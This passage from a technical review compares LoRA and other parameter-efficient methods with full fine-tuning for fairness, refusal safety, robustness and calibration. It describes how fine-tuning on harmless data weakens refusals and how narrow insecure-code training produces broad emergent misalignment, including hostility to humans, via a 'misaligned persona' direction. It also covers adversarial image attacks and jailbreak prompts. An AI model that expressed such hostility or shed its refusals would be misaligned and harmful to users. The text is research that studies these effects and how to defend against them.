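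Someone who uses LoRA at a low rank without tuning the learning rate may well end up with a toxic model like the one Das and colleagues describe, whatever the cause. Anyone using LoRA to remove a harmful behaviour needs to check that the behaviour is gone.

### When training fewer parameters makes a model fairer

*FairTune* (Dutt, Bohdal and colleagues, 2023) argues that large models trained on small medical datasets overfit rather than underfit. Such a model can fit the training data perfectly, with no errors for any group. Unfairness then appears only on new patients, because what the model learned generalizes better to some groups than to others. If so, training fewer parameters could make the model fairer by limiting overfitting.

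Penalising unequal errors during training does nothing here, since there are no training errors left to equalise. FairTune instead uses validation data, which the model hasn't trained on. It divides a 12-layer image model into 36 parts (the attention, feed-forward and normalisation parts of each layer) and selects which of them to train. There are 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, combinations, so a search program tries a limited number. For each one, it tunes the model normally and measures the results for the worst-served group on the validation data. Full fine-tuning is one of the options, since one combination trains every part. The search also adjusts the learning rate, which is another way to limit how much the model changes.

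Dutt and colleagues report that their PEFT method gives fairer results than full fine-tuning on a range of medical image datasets. Because the method selects directly for fairness, this doesn't show that other PEFT methods would also be fairer.

Sukumaran, Romero-Sorian and colleagues (2024), in *FairLoRA*, provide a more direct comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning. They tuned three image models (CLIP, DINO and ViT) and found no systematic pattern of LoRA harming particular groups. They also added a penalty for unequal losses:

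total loss = L + λ Σ (L_g − L̄)²

L is the ordinary loss, L_g is the loss for group g, L̄ is the average of the group losses, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If two groups have losses of 0.2 and 0.6, their average is 0.4 and the penalty is λ × (0.04 + 0.04) = 0.08λ. The penalty would be zero if the losses were equal.

The table gives the F1 score for the worst-served class, averaged over three seeds. F1 combines the share of a class's images that the model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. GeoDE contains photographs of 40 kinds of object from around the world, and Waterbirds contains images of land birds and water birds. As in the sentiment tests, these classes are not groups of people.

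| Data and model | LoRA | LoRA with penalty | Full | Full with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoDE, CLIP | 87.2 | 88.9 | 88.3 | 88.1 |
| GeoDE, DINO | 87.0 | 87.7 | 83.1 | 84.0 |
| GeoDE, ViT | 86.8 | 87.1 | 87.0 | 87.4 |
| Waterbirds, CLIP | 72.7 | 73.5 | 67.4 | 67.2 |
| Waterbirds, DINO | 77.1 | 77.0 | 64.9 | 64.4 |
| Waterbirds, ViT | 82.1 | 80.5 | 77.9 | 76.1 |

The penalty clearly helped LoRA only with CLIP on GeoDE. Its other effects were no larger than the variation between seeds. The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning made a much bigger difference on Waterbirds, where LoRA did better with all three models. LoRA was also less affected by changes of background. With DINO, the gap in true positive rates between land and water backgrounds was 31.6 points under LoRA and 52.9 under full fine-tuning.

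Waterbirds has only 4,795 training images, so these results are consistent with the overfitting explanation. But LoRA was also more accurate overall than full fine-tuning (89.3% against 83.1% with DINO), so the two methods weren't compared at equal accuracy. Higher ranks didn't reliably make the models fairer, although ranks below 4 often reduced performance.

### Medical images and clinical decisions

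Much of the new work since 2025 has been medical, and it does not show that training more parameters consistently makes a model fairer or less fair. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, froze a chest X-ray model and trained three kinds of add-on to detect eight conditions: a linear classifier, a small network with about 600,000 parameters, and an attention module with 37.8 million. They did not test LoRA or full fine-tuning. To compare groups fairly, they resampled the test images so that each group was equally represented and the conditions kept their usual frequency.

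The attention module was the most accurate for every condition. It ranked a random patient with pneumonia above a random one without it 85.5% of the time, compared with 79.1% for the linear classifier. But its effect on fairness varied, narrowing the gaps between races for lung lesions and widening them for pneumonia. Only the gaps between X-ray views, such as frontal and side, shrank fairly consistently.

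Group size also doesn't reliably predict which groups a model does worse for. Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *FairLLaVA*, report that several models that write X-ray reports do worse for White patients in one large dataset, even though they are its largest racial group. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) suggests a reason. Its experiments used PEFT to tune a chest X-ray model on training data with different mixes of groups. Balancing the types of image raised accuracy for those subgroups by about 3 points, while balancing demographic groups mattered less. This matched the paper's prediction, which was based on how far apart the groups were in the base model's internal representations. If the model represents two groups similarly, what it learns from one also helps the other.

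Other studies compare LoRA with the base model or with another PEFT method. In *mFARM* (2025), LoRA raised one medical language model's accuracy at emergency triage from 49% to 74%, and fairness changed little for most models. The base models often gave the same answer, such as "yes", to every case. A model that does this is useless, but its DPD and EOD are zero because it treats all groups identically. *FairFedMed* (2025) tested training shared between hospitals that keep their own data. Switching from prompt tuning to LoRA raised the overall score by 3% and a score that also accounts for gaps between groups by 6%. Prompt tuning may have underfit because it trains fewer parameters, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

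### Removing demographic information

Some methods try to make a model fairer by hiding the patient's demographic group from it. X-rays contain signs of race, sex and age that a model can detect and might use as shortcuts instead of looking for disease. FairLLaVA, by Bhosale and colleagues, discourages this by adding a penalty to LoRA training. It trains a small classifier to predict a patient's demographic group from the internal state of the report-writing model. It then freezes the classifier and adjusts the LoRA matrices so that the internal state contains less information about the group.

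The penalty compares how well the classifier predicts a patient's group from that patient's own state with how well it does so from other patients' states. If it gives a patient's true sex a probability of 0.8 from the patient's own state and 0.5 from another patient's, the difference in logarithms is ln 0.8 − ln 0.5 = 0.47. When the state contains no information about sex, the average difference is zero. The classifier and the LoRA matrices are trained in turns, so the classifier is repeatedly retrained on whatever information about sex remains.

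Bhosale and colleagues score the results with an equity-scaled measure, which divides the overall score by 1 plus the gap between the best- and worst-served groups. When the overall score measures whether the reports describe the right findings, FairLLaVA's equity-scaled score is 19.4 for gender and 6.3 for race, compared with 9.2 and 4.1 for LLaVA-Rad, an existing X-ray model. On another clinical measure, FairLLaVA scores lower than LLaVA-Rad for race, at 3.1 compared with 4.0.

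The formula is very sensitive to small gaps. A model that scores 30 with a gap of 4 gets 30/5 = 6, while one that scores 20 with a gap of 1 gets 20/2 = 10, even if it is worse for every group. The gaps themselves changed less, with a useful improvement for age and small ones for race and gender. When the researchers compared patients who differed in only one of the three attributes, the gap in correct findings fell from 10.4 points to 7.3 for age, from 3.6 to 3.3 for race and from 1.2 to 1.1 for gender.

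Gupta and colleagues give a reason not to judge a model's fairness by how little demographic information its layers contain. In their X-ray model, the early layers contained the least information about race, yet add-ons that used those layers had some of the largest gaps between races. A model can perform worse for some groups without using race as a shortcut, for example if a disease is harder to see in their images.

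*Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (2025) leaves the demographic information in place. It uses LoRA to train only 0.06% of the model's parameters, and it gives some groups more weight during training, penalises unequal performance, or does both. Hospitals may find any of these methods hard to use because the methods require each patient's demographic group, and Bhosale and colleagues note that many clinical datasets have incomplete or unreliable demographic records.

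## Does fine-tuning on harmless data weaken refusals or increase stereotyping?

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a chat model's refusals. In the direct comparisons so far, full fine-tuning weakens them about as much as LoRA does, or more. The size of the effect depends heavily on the data and the training settings, and sometimes refusals get stronger instead. There is less evidence on stereotyping. In experiments by Taraghi and colleagues, tuned models guessed more often when they should have answered that they didn't know, but their guesses were not consistently more stereotypical.

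### Llama 2 after one pass through Alpaca

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that developers can weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. They tuned Llama 2 7B Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They first removed the few examples that touched on safety, to imitate a developer who hadn't considered it. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst score rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5. After tuning on Dolly, the shares were 12.1% and 23.9%.

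Those Llama 2 figures come from full fine-tuning. PEFT looked worse, but nearly all of the difference came from the batch size. After one pass through Alpaca, the rate of harmful answers was 25.2% with LoRA, 24.8% with prefix tuning and 26.4% with LLaMA-Adapter, a relative of prefix tuning. Qi and colleagues used the recommended settings for each method, which meant 128 examples per update for full fine-tuning and 16 for the PEFT methods. One pass through the 50,000 examples therefore took about 390 updates with full fine-tuning and 3,125 with PEFT. When they ran full fine-tuning with batches of 16, the rate was 23.6%, or 78 harmful answers out of 330, compared with LoRA's 83. With a higher learning rate as well, it was 46.4%.

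Longer training didn't make Llama 2 less safe. The share of harmful requests it answered was 16.7% after three passes through the data and 13.0% after five, perhaps because an overfitted model gets worse at answering all requests, including harmful ones.

### Everyday instructions and maths problems

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made a much larger comparison of 138 tuned versions of eight newer chat models. They tuned the models on three sets of general instructions (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca, which covers programming) and two narrower sets (school maths problems and medical exam questions). They counted a model's refusals as weakened if the share of harmful requests it complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points after tuning.

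By that standard, LoRA training on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs on the seven main models. Dolly did so in 18 of 21 and Code-Alpaca in 15. The two narrower sets mostly left refusals unchanged, except in OLMo 2 13B, where maths problems raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B refused to explain how to rob a bank before fine-tuning. It began to answer after training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, but still refused after the same amount of training on maths problems.

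Cao and colleagues also ran full fine-tuning on the three instruction sets for two of the models. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before tuning, 34% to 59% after LoRA, and 54% to 84% after full fine-tuning. Qwen3 8B complied with 23% to 34% after LoRA and 41% to 71% after full fine-tuning. Both methods used the same number of updates, and LoRA's learning rate was ten times as high, which is about the usual ratio between their best rates. These results fit the prediction that a restricted update preserves more of the base model's behaviour. However, LoRA may have kept more refusals partly because it learned less. It changed only the attention matrices, where it learns less than in the feed-forward matrices, and the comparison did not match the models on how well they had learned the instructions.

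Runs that differed only in their random seed ended up a median of 5 points apart in harmful compliance, and in one case 26 points apart, so comparing methods on one run each could easily rank them in the wrong order.

Qi and colleagues suggested two reasons why harmless data might weaken refusals. The model might lose its ability to recognize harmful requests, or training it to be helpful might work against its caution. Cao and colleagues tested the first with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state. They trained the probes on each original model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied them to the tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes still separated the two kinds almost perfectly in every tuned model, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. But a few tokens later, just before the answer begins, the separation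 shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in models with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others.

So the tuned models still seem to encode that a request is harmful, but answer it anyway. The probes can't show that the model uses this information, and their near-perfect scores are partly due to the harmful and harmless requests coming from different collections. On requests from other sources, models with weakened refusals kept 84% of the original separation at the end of the request, still far more than the 46% they kept just before the answer.

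### When a single letter counts as unsafe

Findings conflict on which tasks are safe to train on. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on the same school maths problems substantially weakened the safety of Llama 3.1 8B, but the versions that Cao and colleagues trained on their two narrower tasks complied with at most 1.4% of harmful requests. The base model and the maths data were the same, so the difference presumably comes from the training settings or the safety tests.

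Safety tests of fine-tuned models can mislead. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tuned four small Llama and Qwen models with LoRA and tracked their accuracy and their answers to 1,840 unsafe prompts. One Qwen model, trained on multiple-choice science questions, went from 27% harmful answers to 49%. But models trained on this data often replied to everything with a single letter, and Llama Guard, the model used to judge the answers, marked many of those letters as unsafe, so the lost ability to converse was measured as a loss of safety.

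The measured effect also depended on the choice of prompts. After training on maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than before on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another. For most models and tasks, harmfulness rose during the first one or two passes through the data and then fell, so a study that stops after one pass may test a model when it is near its most harmful. The most accurate versions, which a developer would most likely use, usually came from the last pass.

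### Four PEFT methods on four chat models

Taraghi and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of PEFT methods. They chose the methods from their census of Hugging Face and applied LoRA, IA3, prompt tuning and P-tuning to chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 7B. They trained on about 20,800 examples each from UltraChat and UltraFeedback, two cleaned collections of conversations.

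The researchers used six training settings, which varied the dataset, the learning rate (0.00002 or 0.001), the number of passes (one or five) and the training method. Four settings used ordinary training on example answers. The other two used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. DPO didn't work with Gemma for technical reasons. Three runs of each combination produced 264 models. Ten failed to produce valid output, and the researchers removed another 19 whose conversation had become extremely poor, which left 235.

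The safety test was HEx-PHI, the set of 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues had built, with 30 in each of 11 categories. Llama Guard 2 judged whether each answer was safe. The models' safety differed widely before fine-tuning.

| Base model | Safe answers | Correct on ambiguous questions | Correct on disambiguated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93.9% | 57% | 90% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.1% | 28% | 87% |
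| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.9% | 95% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2% | 66% | 83% |

(The last two columns belong to the stereotyping test described below.)

Across all the tuned models, safety fell by an average of 2.58 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, but the changes varied widely. IA3 and LoRA tended to raise safety, while prompt tuning and P-tuning tended to lower it. The standard deviation of the changes was 3.1 points with IA3 and 10.9 with P-tuning. Among the base models, it was 5.8 points for Qwen and 14.8 for Mistral. Mistral often became safer with LoRA or IA3 and much less safe with P-tuning. Gemma was the only base model with a significant average decline. The dataset, learning rate and number of passes had no consistent effect on safety.

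P-tuning lowered average safety in all 11 categories and prompt tuning in seven, while LoRA and IA3 each raised it in six. These category results are uncertain because each category had only 30 requests, so one answer moves a model's score by 3.3 points. Some of the largest drops were in child abuse and adult content, which had been among the safest categories and so had almost no room to improve. Three of the four base models had a perfect score on child abuse content, so any change had to be a decline. Malware was the only category to improve significantly, and Mistral had started with only 4 safe answers out of 30 in that category.

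To check whether the effect was specific to conversation data, the researchers trained another 96 models on Code-Alpaca, using only the lower learning rate and ordinary training. These models were significantly less safe than the base models, but did not differ significantly in safety from matching models trained on conversations. The prompt-based methods again reduced safety the most.

### Guessing who is bad at maths

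To measure stereotyping, Taraghi and colleagues used BBQ-Lite, a set of multiple-choice questions about nine characteristics such as age, religion and nationality. They corrected or removed 232 faulty questions, which left 15,876. In their example, a boy and a girl stay after a maths class to talk to the teacher, and the model must say whether the boy, the girl or "unknown" is bad at maths. This version is ambiguous, so the right answer is "unknown". The disambiguated version adds that the girl found the class too easy while the boy was afraid of failing, which makes "the boy" correct. Other versions ask who is good at maths, so a model can't do well by always naming the same person.

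A bias score shows which way the answers lean. Leaving out the "unknown" answers, it is

bias = 2 × (stereotyped answers / all remaining answers) − 1

The score runs from −1 to 1, and zero means the answers fit the stereotype and go against it equally often. For ambiguous questions, the researchers multiply the score by the share of wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 100 ambiguous questions with 60 "unknowns", 30 stereotyped guesses and 10 guesses in the other direction. The score before multiplying is 2 × 30/40 − 1 = 0.5. Multiplying by 0.4, the share of wrong answers, gives 0.2, which equals the 30% of stereotyped answers minus the 10% in the other direction.

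Tuning made the models less accurate on both kinds of question. Accuracy fell more on ambiguous questions, where a quarter of the results were at least 13 points below the base model, and a quarter of Llama's were at least 30 points below. The largest drops were on questions about sexual orientation and nationality. DPO did less harm than ordinary training, and the lower learning rate did less harm than the higher one.

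More wrong answers do not necessarily mean more bias. In the example above, if the model made 13 more guesses, split evenly between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers, its score would stay at about 0.2, although users would see more of both. On ambiguous questions, the bias score did not change significantly overall. It fell for Gemma, which also became less accurate, and rose for Mistral. On disambiguated questions, where the text contains the answer, bias increased significantly overall, but the effect was small. Both accuracy and bias got worse on the disambiguated questions about race and disability, which is stronger evidence of stereotyping because the model did not need to guess.

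### Are LoRA and IA3 really safer?

Taraghi and colleagues advise developers to prefer LoRA and IA3 to prompt-based methods. Their study included no fully fine-tuned models, so this advice applies only to choosing among PEFT methods, and even that ranking is less certain than it appears.

The paper's summary describes the safety gains from LoRA and IA3 as statistically significant, but LoRA's gain over the base models narrowly missed the threshold (p = 0.0587). That gain also probably came mostly from Mistral, which had a low starting score and often improved under LoRA. Llama, Qwen and Gemma stayed fairly close to their starting scores. If Mistral alone became 20 points safer, the average over the four models would rise by 5 points.

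The researchers also varied each method's settings while holding everything else constant, training for five passes through UltraFeedback at the lower learning rate. The table shows the average change from the base models in percentage points.

| Method and setting | Safety | Accuracy, ambiguous | Accuracy, disambiguated |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 4 | +4.9 | −5.9 | +0.2 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | +6.1 | −7.4 | −7.3 |
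| LoRA, rank 16 | +7.1 | −6.0 | −8.1 |
| IA3, with queries | +1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| IA3, with keys | +0.9 | −8.5 | −1.2 |
| Prompt tuning, 20 vectors | −6.3 | −9.4 | −12.5 |
| Prompt tuning, 50 vectors | −8.2 | −26.7 | −13.5 |
| Prompt tuning, 100 vectors | −13.2 | −32.8 | −24.3 |
| P-tuning, 20 vectors | −15.3 | −21.6 | −9.6 |
| P-tuning, 50 vectors | +2.3 | −24.0 | −19.3 |
| P-tuning, 100 vectors | +2.6 | −22.3 | −18.1 |

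The main experiments used P-tuning with 20 vectors, where it looked like the least safe method. With 50 or 100 vectors, it improved safety more than IA3 did. This change may be partly chance, because the researchers tested only four base models and found no statistically reliable difference between any two settings of the same method. Still, P-tuning's average effect on safety can change sign with the number of vectors, so results from one setting aren't enough to call it unsafe. The accuracy results are more consistent, since both prompt-based methods lost accuracy with every number of vectors tested.

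One possible explanation for the ranking is that LoRA and IA3 changed the models less, which is quite plausible for IA3. Its main setting, which rescaled queries, values and feed-forward activations, left average accuracy and bias on BBQ-Lite unchanged to three decimal places, and its safety gain of 1 point amounts to about three answers out of 330. The low learning rate may explain this. Adam typically moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so at 0.00002 even a thousand steps in the same direction would take an IA3 entry only from 1 to about 1.02. But IA3 isn't harmless in every form. The version with keys instead of queries, which is closer to the original design, lost 8.5 points of accuracy on ambiguous questions at the same learning rate.

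LoRA did well on safety, but a small change to the models can't be the whole reason. LoRA did not significantly change their general quality as conversation partners, which GPT-4o scored from 1 to 10, while the other three methods did, the prompt-based ones most strongly. But LoRA reduced accuracy on ambiguous questions at every rank. At rank 16, the most common rank in the newer count of published adapters, it also reduced accuracy on disambiguated questions by 8.1 points.

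The prompt-based methods may also have been at a disadvantage because, unlike LoRA and IA3, they don't start out identical to the base model. A trained prompt puts extra vectors in front of the text from the first step. If the learning rate is too low, these vectors stay close to their arbitrary starting values and mainly act as noise. Qi and colleagues used a recommended rate of 0.01 for prefix tuning, which is 500 times the lower rate here and 10 times the higher one. The table is consistent with this explanation for prompt tuning, where longer prompts did more damage. Testing the models with untrained prompts would show how much of the harm came from training.

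Of the 19 models removed because they conversed poorly, 13 were Llama models with prompt tuning, and another two prompt-tuned Llama models had failed outright. That left at most 3 of the original 18, so the conclusion that Llama's safety is stable is poorly supported for prompt tuning.

GPT-4.1 rejudged 19,800 of the answers and ranked the methods in the same order as Llama Guard 2, so the choice of judge was not the main problem. For example, the two judges rated 15.8% and 13.8% of answers unsafe for LoRA at rank 4, compared with 32.5% and 34.1% for P-tuning.

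Developers can't assume that LoRA will always do as well as it did here. Cao and colleagues used LoRA at rank 16 to train on different instructions, with a learning rate ten times the lower one used here, and refusals weakened in most runs.

### Broad misbehaviour from a narrow update

In related work, researchers fine-tune models on data that is harmful in only one narrow way. The models may then misbehave on unrelated subjects too, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the original example, models fine-tuned to answer programming requests with insecure code sometimes expressed hostility to humans in ordinary conversation.

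The update can be very small. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a 2025 set-up that produced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 LoRA adapter, and retests it in a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters. In the example model from earlier, a rank-1 update to one square matrix has 8,192 parameters, or about one for every 800,000 in the model. But the set-up also used an α of 256, which multiplies BA by 256 at rank 1. A single direction may also be enough to produce misalignment if it affects behaviour in general.

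Training more parameters can produce less misbehaviour. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5 32B on 6,000 pieces of insecure code, using either LoRA at rank 32 or full fine-tuning. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. After LoRA, 3.4% of the answers were coherent and misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning.

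They argue that the base model already contains a general "misaligned persona", a direction in its internal state that makes many kinds of bad behaviour more likely. Moving the model along that direction is an easy way to make insecure code more probable. In their account, LoRA does this because its capacity is limited, while full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the coding habit separately. In support, they found that LoRA moved the model towards the direction and full fine-tuning moved it away. But with a second, independently built measure of the direction, both methods moved the chat model away from it, full fine-tuning further than LoRA.

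This is the clearest case so far in which LoRA had a worse side effect than full fine-tuning, but the difference doesn't extend to all harmful data. When Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned on openly bad medical advice, from a dataset that Turner and colleagues released, full fine-tuning also made the model misbehave broadly, in roughly a fifth of its answers. They have not tested whether the difference on insecure code holds outside the Qwen2.5 family.

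LoRA doesn't cause emergent misalignment without bad data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) used LoRA at rank 32 to tune eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, it also trained models on the same prompts with good answers, keeping the random seed and all other settings the same. Those models showed almost no misalignment. A developer judging an adapter's risk therefore learns more from its training answers than from its parameter count.

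### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to mix examples of refusals into the training data. Qi and colleagues added 250, 500 or 1,000 of them to Alpaca before tuning GPT-3.5. The share of answers with the worst score fell from 31.8% to between 19.7% and 22.1%, but adding more examples didn't steadily improve the result. The share was still far above the 5.5% measured before tuning. Qi and colleagues didn't measure whether the extra examples made the model less useful.

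Safe LoRA modifies the LoRA update after fine-tuning. It needs the weights of both the chat model and the pretrained model it came from, and treats the difference between them as an approximation of what safety training changed. For each layer, it projects the LoRA update onto the directions in that difference. If the projected update is too dissimilar to the original, Safe LoRA uses the projected one. This requires no extra training or data, but it can discard part of what the model learned about its task.

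Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested Safe LoRA independently. The table compares the most accurate LoRA version with the most accurate Safe LoRA version on the two tasks that require longer answers.

| Task and model | Harmful before tuning | Harmful, LoRA | Harmful, Safe LoRA | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Llama 1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 7.2% | 35.8% | 32.7% |
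| Maths, Llama 8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.2% | 68.5% | 67.8% |
| Maths, Qwen 4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 6.9% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
| Maths, Qwen 8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| Science, Llama 1B | 9.4% | 10.8% | 8.3% | 55.4% | 47.4% |
| Science, Llama 8B | 5.1% | 3.6% | 6.7% | 74.1% | 69.9% |
| Science, Qwen 4B | 27.0% | 14.2% | 8.3% | 75.3% | 76.8% |
| Science, Qwen 8B | 6.8% | 5.7% | 9.7% | 77.7% | 75.9% |

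On maths, Safe LoRA made all four models safer, with little or no loss of accuracy except in the smallest. On science, it made two of the four both less safe and less accurate. Choosing the safest Safe LoRA version instead of the most accurate can greatly reduce accuracy. For Llama 8B on maths, the safest version cut harmful answers to 2.5%, but accuracy fell to 49.7%, barely above the 45.9% the model had scored before any tuning. In most of these cases, ordinary LoRA had changed safety by less than 3 points, so there was often little damage to repair.

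SaLoRA instead constrains the update during training, so that the model's internal responses to harmful prompts stay about the same. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested it on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on harmless data raised the refusal rate from 82% to 95% with ordinary LoRA and to 99% with SaLoRA, so here too, ordinary LoRA did not weaken refusals. A higher refusal rate is an improvement only if the model still answers harmless questions that sound dangerous. SaLoRA gave only limited protection when the training data included openly harmful examples, and someone who sets out to remove a model's safeguards can usually do so.

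Models trained on maths problems with RefusalGuard, which is designed to preserve the internal structure behind refusals, kept much more of their original safety than models trained with ordinary LoRA. Their maths scores remained competitive.

LoRA can also help restore safety. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) trained LoRA adapters on refusals alone and added them to existing models as a "safety patch". The patches improved safety in several kinds of model with almost no loss of general performance. A developer could train such a patch after fine-tuning for a task, but would then have to test the combined model, because a later update can undo an earlier one.

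## Do the tuned models withstand altered inputs, and is their confidence reliable?

Fine-tuned image classifiers are easy to fool whichever method tuned them, and language models tuned on small datasets are often far too confident in their answers. The evidence doesn't show that LoRA makes either problem worse than full fine-tuning. In the broadest study of altered images, LoRA balanced accuracy and robustness better than full fine-tuning on four of five datasets, but this advantage depends on stopping training early. The few direct comparisons of calibration have mixed results.

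Inputs can differ from the training data because someone has tampered with them or because the world has changed. Neddo, Atindama and colleagues (2025), in *Elytra*, describe an adversarial example in which a driving system reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign after changes almost too small to see. A system trained on clear daytime photographs might also misread a stop sign in fog. This kind of natural change is called a distribution shift, and the new inputs are called out-of-distribution. A model can cope well with fog and still be easy to attack, because an attacker looks for the change that hurts the model most, while natural changes aren't chosen to cause mistakes.

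### Robustness rises, then falls

In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025), Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues tuned ViT-Base, an image transformer pretrained on 14 million pictures. They used five datasets: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 10 and 100 classes), Caltech-256 (256 kinds of object), CUB-200 (200 bird species) and Stanford Dogs (120 breeds).

The comparison covered seven tuning methods: full fine-tuning, LoRA, bottleneck adapters, IA3, Compacter, BitFit and linear probing. Compacter is an adapter that builds its matrices out of smaller ones to save parameters. BitFit trains only the bias terms, the constants that layers add to their outputs. Linear probing trains only the final classification layer.

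The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the image and keeps the model's weights fixed. At each step, it computes how the loss depends on each pixel and shifts the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss. It then pulls back any pixel that has moved too far from its original value. The limit here was 1/255, or one brightness level on the usual 0–255 scale, and the attack took 15 steps of a quarter level each.

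Most studies test only the finished model, but Li and colleagues also tested models during training, every 50 updates at first. On Caltech-256, models tuned with BitFit, LoRA, adapters or full fine-tuning all reached about 90% accuracy on unaltered images within 1,000 updates. Their accuracy under attack rose to about 25% around update 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training. Robustness rose and then fell with every method. The decline was gentlest on CIFAR-10, whose classes all appear in the pretraining data, and steeper on Caltech-256 and the bird and dog datasets.

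Li and colleagues suggest that the model first relies on sturdy features from pretraining and later picks up fragile ones, which help predict the class but can be reversed by a tiny change. They support this with a simplified classifier that adds up d weak clues, with fine-tuning changing the weights on k of them. By their calculation, the classifier reaches 99% accuracy if each clue has a strength of at least 2.33/√(k + d). Training more weights would then let it rely on weaker, more fragile clues.

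The formula is wrong because it counts the retrained clues a second time, as if they were new evidence. When k equals d, fine-tuning in this model doubles every weight, which changes no prediction, so the required strength should stay at 2.33/√d. The idea about fragile features may still be right, but the support for it has to come from the experiments.

### Where the update goes, and how large it is

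Accuracy and robustness peak at different points in training, so Li and colleagues scored whole training runs. They kept each tested version of a model that no other version beat on both measures. These versions form a curve called the Pareto frontier, and the score is the area under it.

Suppose three versions remain: one with 90% accuracy and 10% robustness, one with 85% and 18%, and one with 75% and 25%. If the curve is drawn as steps, the area is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.85 + 0.07 × 0.75, or about 0.21. A version with 88% accuracy and 9% robustness would not increase the area, because the first version is better on both measures. The table gives the measured areas, where higher is better.

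| Method | Parameters trained | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | Birds | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| LoRA | 1.19% | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Bottleneck adapters | 2.03% | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Compacter | 0.07% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| IA3 | 0.07% | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
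| BitFit | 0.13% | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Linear probing | 0.01% | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The number of trained parameters doesn't predict the score. Compacter and IA3 train the same share of parameters, yet Compacter scores almost twice as high on dogs. Bottleneck adapters train the most parameters of any PEFT method here but come last on Caltech-256 and birds.

Li and colleagues think that location matters more. In their account, changes in and around the attention layers let a model adapt while keeping sturdy features from pretraining. Linear probing changes too little to adapt well, and full fine-tuning disturbs everything. This fits Compacter's lead on the three harder datasets. (The paper's summary puts that lead at 57.5% above average on Caltech-256, but according to its own table, 57.5% is the figure for dogs and the lead on Caltech-256 is 24%.)

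Location can't fully explain the differences, though. Compacter and ordinary adapters are inserted in the same places, but they score 0.34 and 0.21 on Caltech-256. BitFit, which the paper classes as a change at the edges of the network, comes first on two datasets and within 0.01 of first on the other three. Li and colleagues also varied LoRA's rank from 1 to 20, changed the size of the adapters, and compared updates to attention with updates to the feed-forward networks. In finished models, none of these choices was consistently related to robustness, which was low throughout. The experiments therefore show real differences between methods but don't establish what causes them.

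The area also counts versions of the model that most users would never keep. Someone who trains on Caltech-256 until accuracy stops improving ends up with roughly 10% robustness, whether they use LoRA or full fine-tuning. To benefit from a better frontier, they would have to measure robustness during training and accept a less accurate model.

### Natural changes in the data

The same study tested distribution shift with DomainNet, which has about 587,000 images in six styles, including photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches. The researchers tuned each model on one style and tested it on the others. Accuracy on the unfamiliar styles rose along with ordinary accuracy, levelled off below it, and later declined only slightly. Its peak averaged 73% with full fine-tuning, the highest of the seven methods, and 61% with linear probing, the lowest. The PEFT methods differed little from one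 another. Choosing the most accurate version of a model is therefore reasonable for handling natural changes in images, but a poor way to protect against attacks.

In language, accuracy on familiar data can be a much worse guide to accuracy on other data. Alderete and colleagues trained prompt-safety classifiers with 400 million parameters each. All of them beat a prompted 8-billion-parameter model on test prompts from the same source as the training data, but they fell behind it on two of three collections from other sources. On artificial jailbreak prompts, they trailed by 8 to 23 percentage points, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning affected.

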